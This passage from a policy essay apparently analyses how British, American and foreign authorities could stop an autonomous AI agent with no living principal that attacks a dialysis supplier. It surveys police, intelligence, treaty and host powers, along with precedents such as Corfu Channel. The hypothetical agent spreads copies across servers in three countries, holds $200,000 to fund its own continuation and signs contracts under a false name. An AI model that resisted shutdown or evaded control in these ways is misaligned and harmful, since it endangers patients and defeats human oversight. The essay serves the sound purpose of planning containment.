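|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Probable cause to suspect a federal crime | Search and seize the server in Virginia | None; the warrant authorises officers | A crime, if nobody intended the break-in |
| CISA | A request from the victim | Help find and remove the intruder | The victim, who may decline | Any power over the American host |
| FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice | Investigate, or ask a court for an injunction | A person or company | A defendant who has broken the law |
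| US Cyber Command | An authorised military operation | Disable the copy in the third country | None; its own staff act | Presidential approval and the third country's consent |
| British police and NCA | Reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a serious offence | Search for and seize the server in Slough | None; the warrant authorises officers | A crime, if nobody intended the break-in |
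| MI5 | A threat to national security | Wipe the server in Slough under a minister's warrant | None; its own officers act | A grave enough danger |
| GCHQ | A threat to national security | Disable the copy in the third country with a minister's authorisation | None; its own staff act | A grave enough danger and the third country's consent |
| NCSC | A need for advice or help | Advise the victim and help it recover | The victim, who may decline | Any power over the British host |
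| British ministers | An emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare | Make temporary laws ordering hosts to disconnect the agent | Hosts in Britain | Damage on that scale, and any force abroad |
| European Commission, if the third country is in the EU | A systemic risk from a general-purpose model | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The model's provider | Control over copies that people have already downloaded |
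| Police in the third country | Usually a suspected crime under local law | Usually seizure of the server | Usually none | A crime, and a reason to help |

The programmer's executor, the person who settles his affairs, may be more useful than any of the bodies in the table, which lists only public bodies. The executor acts for the estate that owns the agent, can end contracts the programmer made, and can consent to a search. If the FBI has found the wallet's key on the server in Virginia, the executor could use it to move the $200,000 without anyone having to prove a crime.

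This depends on finding an executor willing to act. An executor who learns that her late brother's software is attacking hospitals may want to hire a lawyer before she touches it. She also cannot end a contract that the agent made under a false name after he died.

The hosting companies can act without her, since they normally forbid customers to attack other people's computers. The companies in Slough and Virginia would probably disconnect the agent once officials showed them the evidence. If the company in Slough refused, ministers would have to decide whether the danger to dialysis patients was grave enough to justify an MI5 warrant or emergency regulations. If the company in Virginia refused, no official listed in the American rows of the table could order it to disconnect the agent.

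### The server in the third country

The third copy can continue the attack after the other two have stopped. International law does not allow British and American officers to simply go and collect the server it runs on. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it.

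States disagree about whether a command sent over the internet breaks that rule. France has said that an unauthorised intrusion into French computer systems can violate its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that there was no such specific rule for cyberspace beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. On the British view, GCHQ could delete the third copy without necessarily breaking international law. The third country might disagree, and its police could treat the officers responsible as criminals.

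Officers sometimes access foreign computers anyway. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant to send tracking code to visitors to Playpen, a hidden website for images of child abuse, and the code reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. The FBI could not have known in advance where those computers were. Officials in the dialysis case cannot use that excuse, because they know where the server is.

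Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that companies should be free to stop an agent on systems they control, within limits that governments set in advance, but should need government authorisation to enter a third country's systems. He refers to a recent White House memorandum that lets approved American companies surveil foreign criminal organisations, with written approval for each operation. An agent with nobody behind it is hardly a criminal organisation, so the memorandum would probably not cover it. American approval also does not give a company the consent of the country whose systems it enters.

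The usual way to get that country's help is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence or seize property for a criminal case. This is slow; a review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British investigators can demand data directly from American companies, which is much faster, but the agreement covers only serious crime and does not let them order a server shut down. They would have no similarly direct way to get data from the third country.

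The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty from 2001 with about 80 member countries, offers quicker help. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night, and members can ask one another to preserve data before it disappears. Members must also give their own police the power to "render inaccessible or remove" data during a criminal investigation. If the third country belonged to the convention and wanted to help, its own police could therefore block access to the agent's files or remove them.

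But the convention provides for cooperation on criminal offences, and its offence of illegal access requires intent. If British officials reported that the programmer was dead and had told the agent to obey the law, the third country could reply that there was no crime to investigate. The convention's wording allows for help while it is still unclear whether a crime was committed, so officials would do better to ask on the first day than to wait until they have the full facts.

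The UN Convention against Cybercrime also requires intention for its offence of illegal access, and it expressly denies members any right to do another state's police work on that state's territory. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it takes effect after 40 countries have ratified it. It could, however, bring in countries such as Russia and China, which have stayed out of the Budapest Convention.

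Britain could instead argue that the third country has a duty to stop the attack. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

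This is the most promising precedent for an agent without a principal, since the court could assign responsibility without finding a culprit. It would also give British officials a practical first step, which is to send the third country a formal notice with the server's address so that its government could no longer claim that it did not know.

States disagree about whether the duty applies to cyberspace. UN members have endorsed a version of it as a voluntary norm, and some states, including France and Germany, regard it as law. Britain and the United States have both said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule, so in the dialysis case they would be demanding that another country fulfill a duty they do not accept as binding. Supporters of the rule usually limit it to serious harm and to what a government can reasonably do. Disabling a company that keeps dialysis patients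 alive would probably count as serious harm, but trying to steal an order book might not.

If the third country did nothing, Britain could plead necessity. This doctrine excuses a breach of international law that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Unlike countermeasures, necessity does not require the other state to have broken the law first. Gruetzemacher sets the international politics aside, but writes that dealing with a deeply embedded AI system would need "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". Necessity is the best legal argument for acting alone, but it would be hard to make while contacting the foreign host might still work.

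The national cyber response team should therefore start by calling its counterpart in the country where the server is. These teams regularly share the addresses of attacking machines, and they don't need a crime or a treaty to do so. Officials could also ask the issuer of any stablecoins the agent holds to freeze them, since $200,000 could pay for the foreign server for years.

### One lead body or several

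Shared roles work well when everyone agrees on what kind of incident they are facing. In the dialysis case, the attack looks like a crime on the first day and an accident a week later, and it could become a civil emergency if hospitals started running short of equipment. If the lead changed each time, each new body would have to learn the case while the agent was still active. A single lead would stay in place throughout and give the company in Leeds one number to call, which would help because the company cannot tell whether its intruder has a principal.

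The European Union similarly requires each member country to name an authority to manage large cyber crises, under its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS 2. A country that names several must say which one coordinates. The directive defines an incident by its effect on data and services, so the coordinator can stay the same if no person turns out to be behind the incident.

A single lead would still depend on other bodies' powers. CISA could lead the whole American response without being able to make the host in Virginia do anything. Congress or Parliament could solve that by giving the lead every power it might need, but one body would then combine policing, spying and regulation, which legislators have mostly kept apart, partly to prevent abuse.

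A better arrangement would make one body responsible for coordinating the case from start to finish, while the police, ministers and intelligence services use their own powers at its request. In Britain, the Cabinet Office is the natural choice because it already coordinates the response to the largest emergencies and the minister for AI made his October announcement from there. It would need technical staff from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, and a list of who can sign each type of order, including overnight.

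The choice is harder in the United States. CISA is better suited than the FBI to an agent without a principal, because CISA can help whether or not there has been a crime. But most intrusions have a human culprit, and the FBI is the right body to look for one. The two agencies could lead jointly at first, with CISA taking over if no person turned out to be responsible. The FBI might be slow to conclude that no person was responsible, because it would then lose the case, so someone else, such as the White House's national cyber director, should make that decision.

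Whichever body leads, an agent can do a lot of damage before officials first meet. Baldoni's proposal for CEPA would let a host suspend the agent or cut off its access at once, under rules the government had already approved. In the dialysis case, this could have stopped the copies in Slough and Virginia on the first evening. The proposal would not have forced an unwilling host to act, and the host in the third country would have needed similar permission from its own government.
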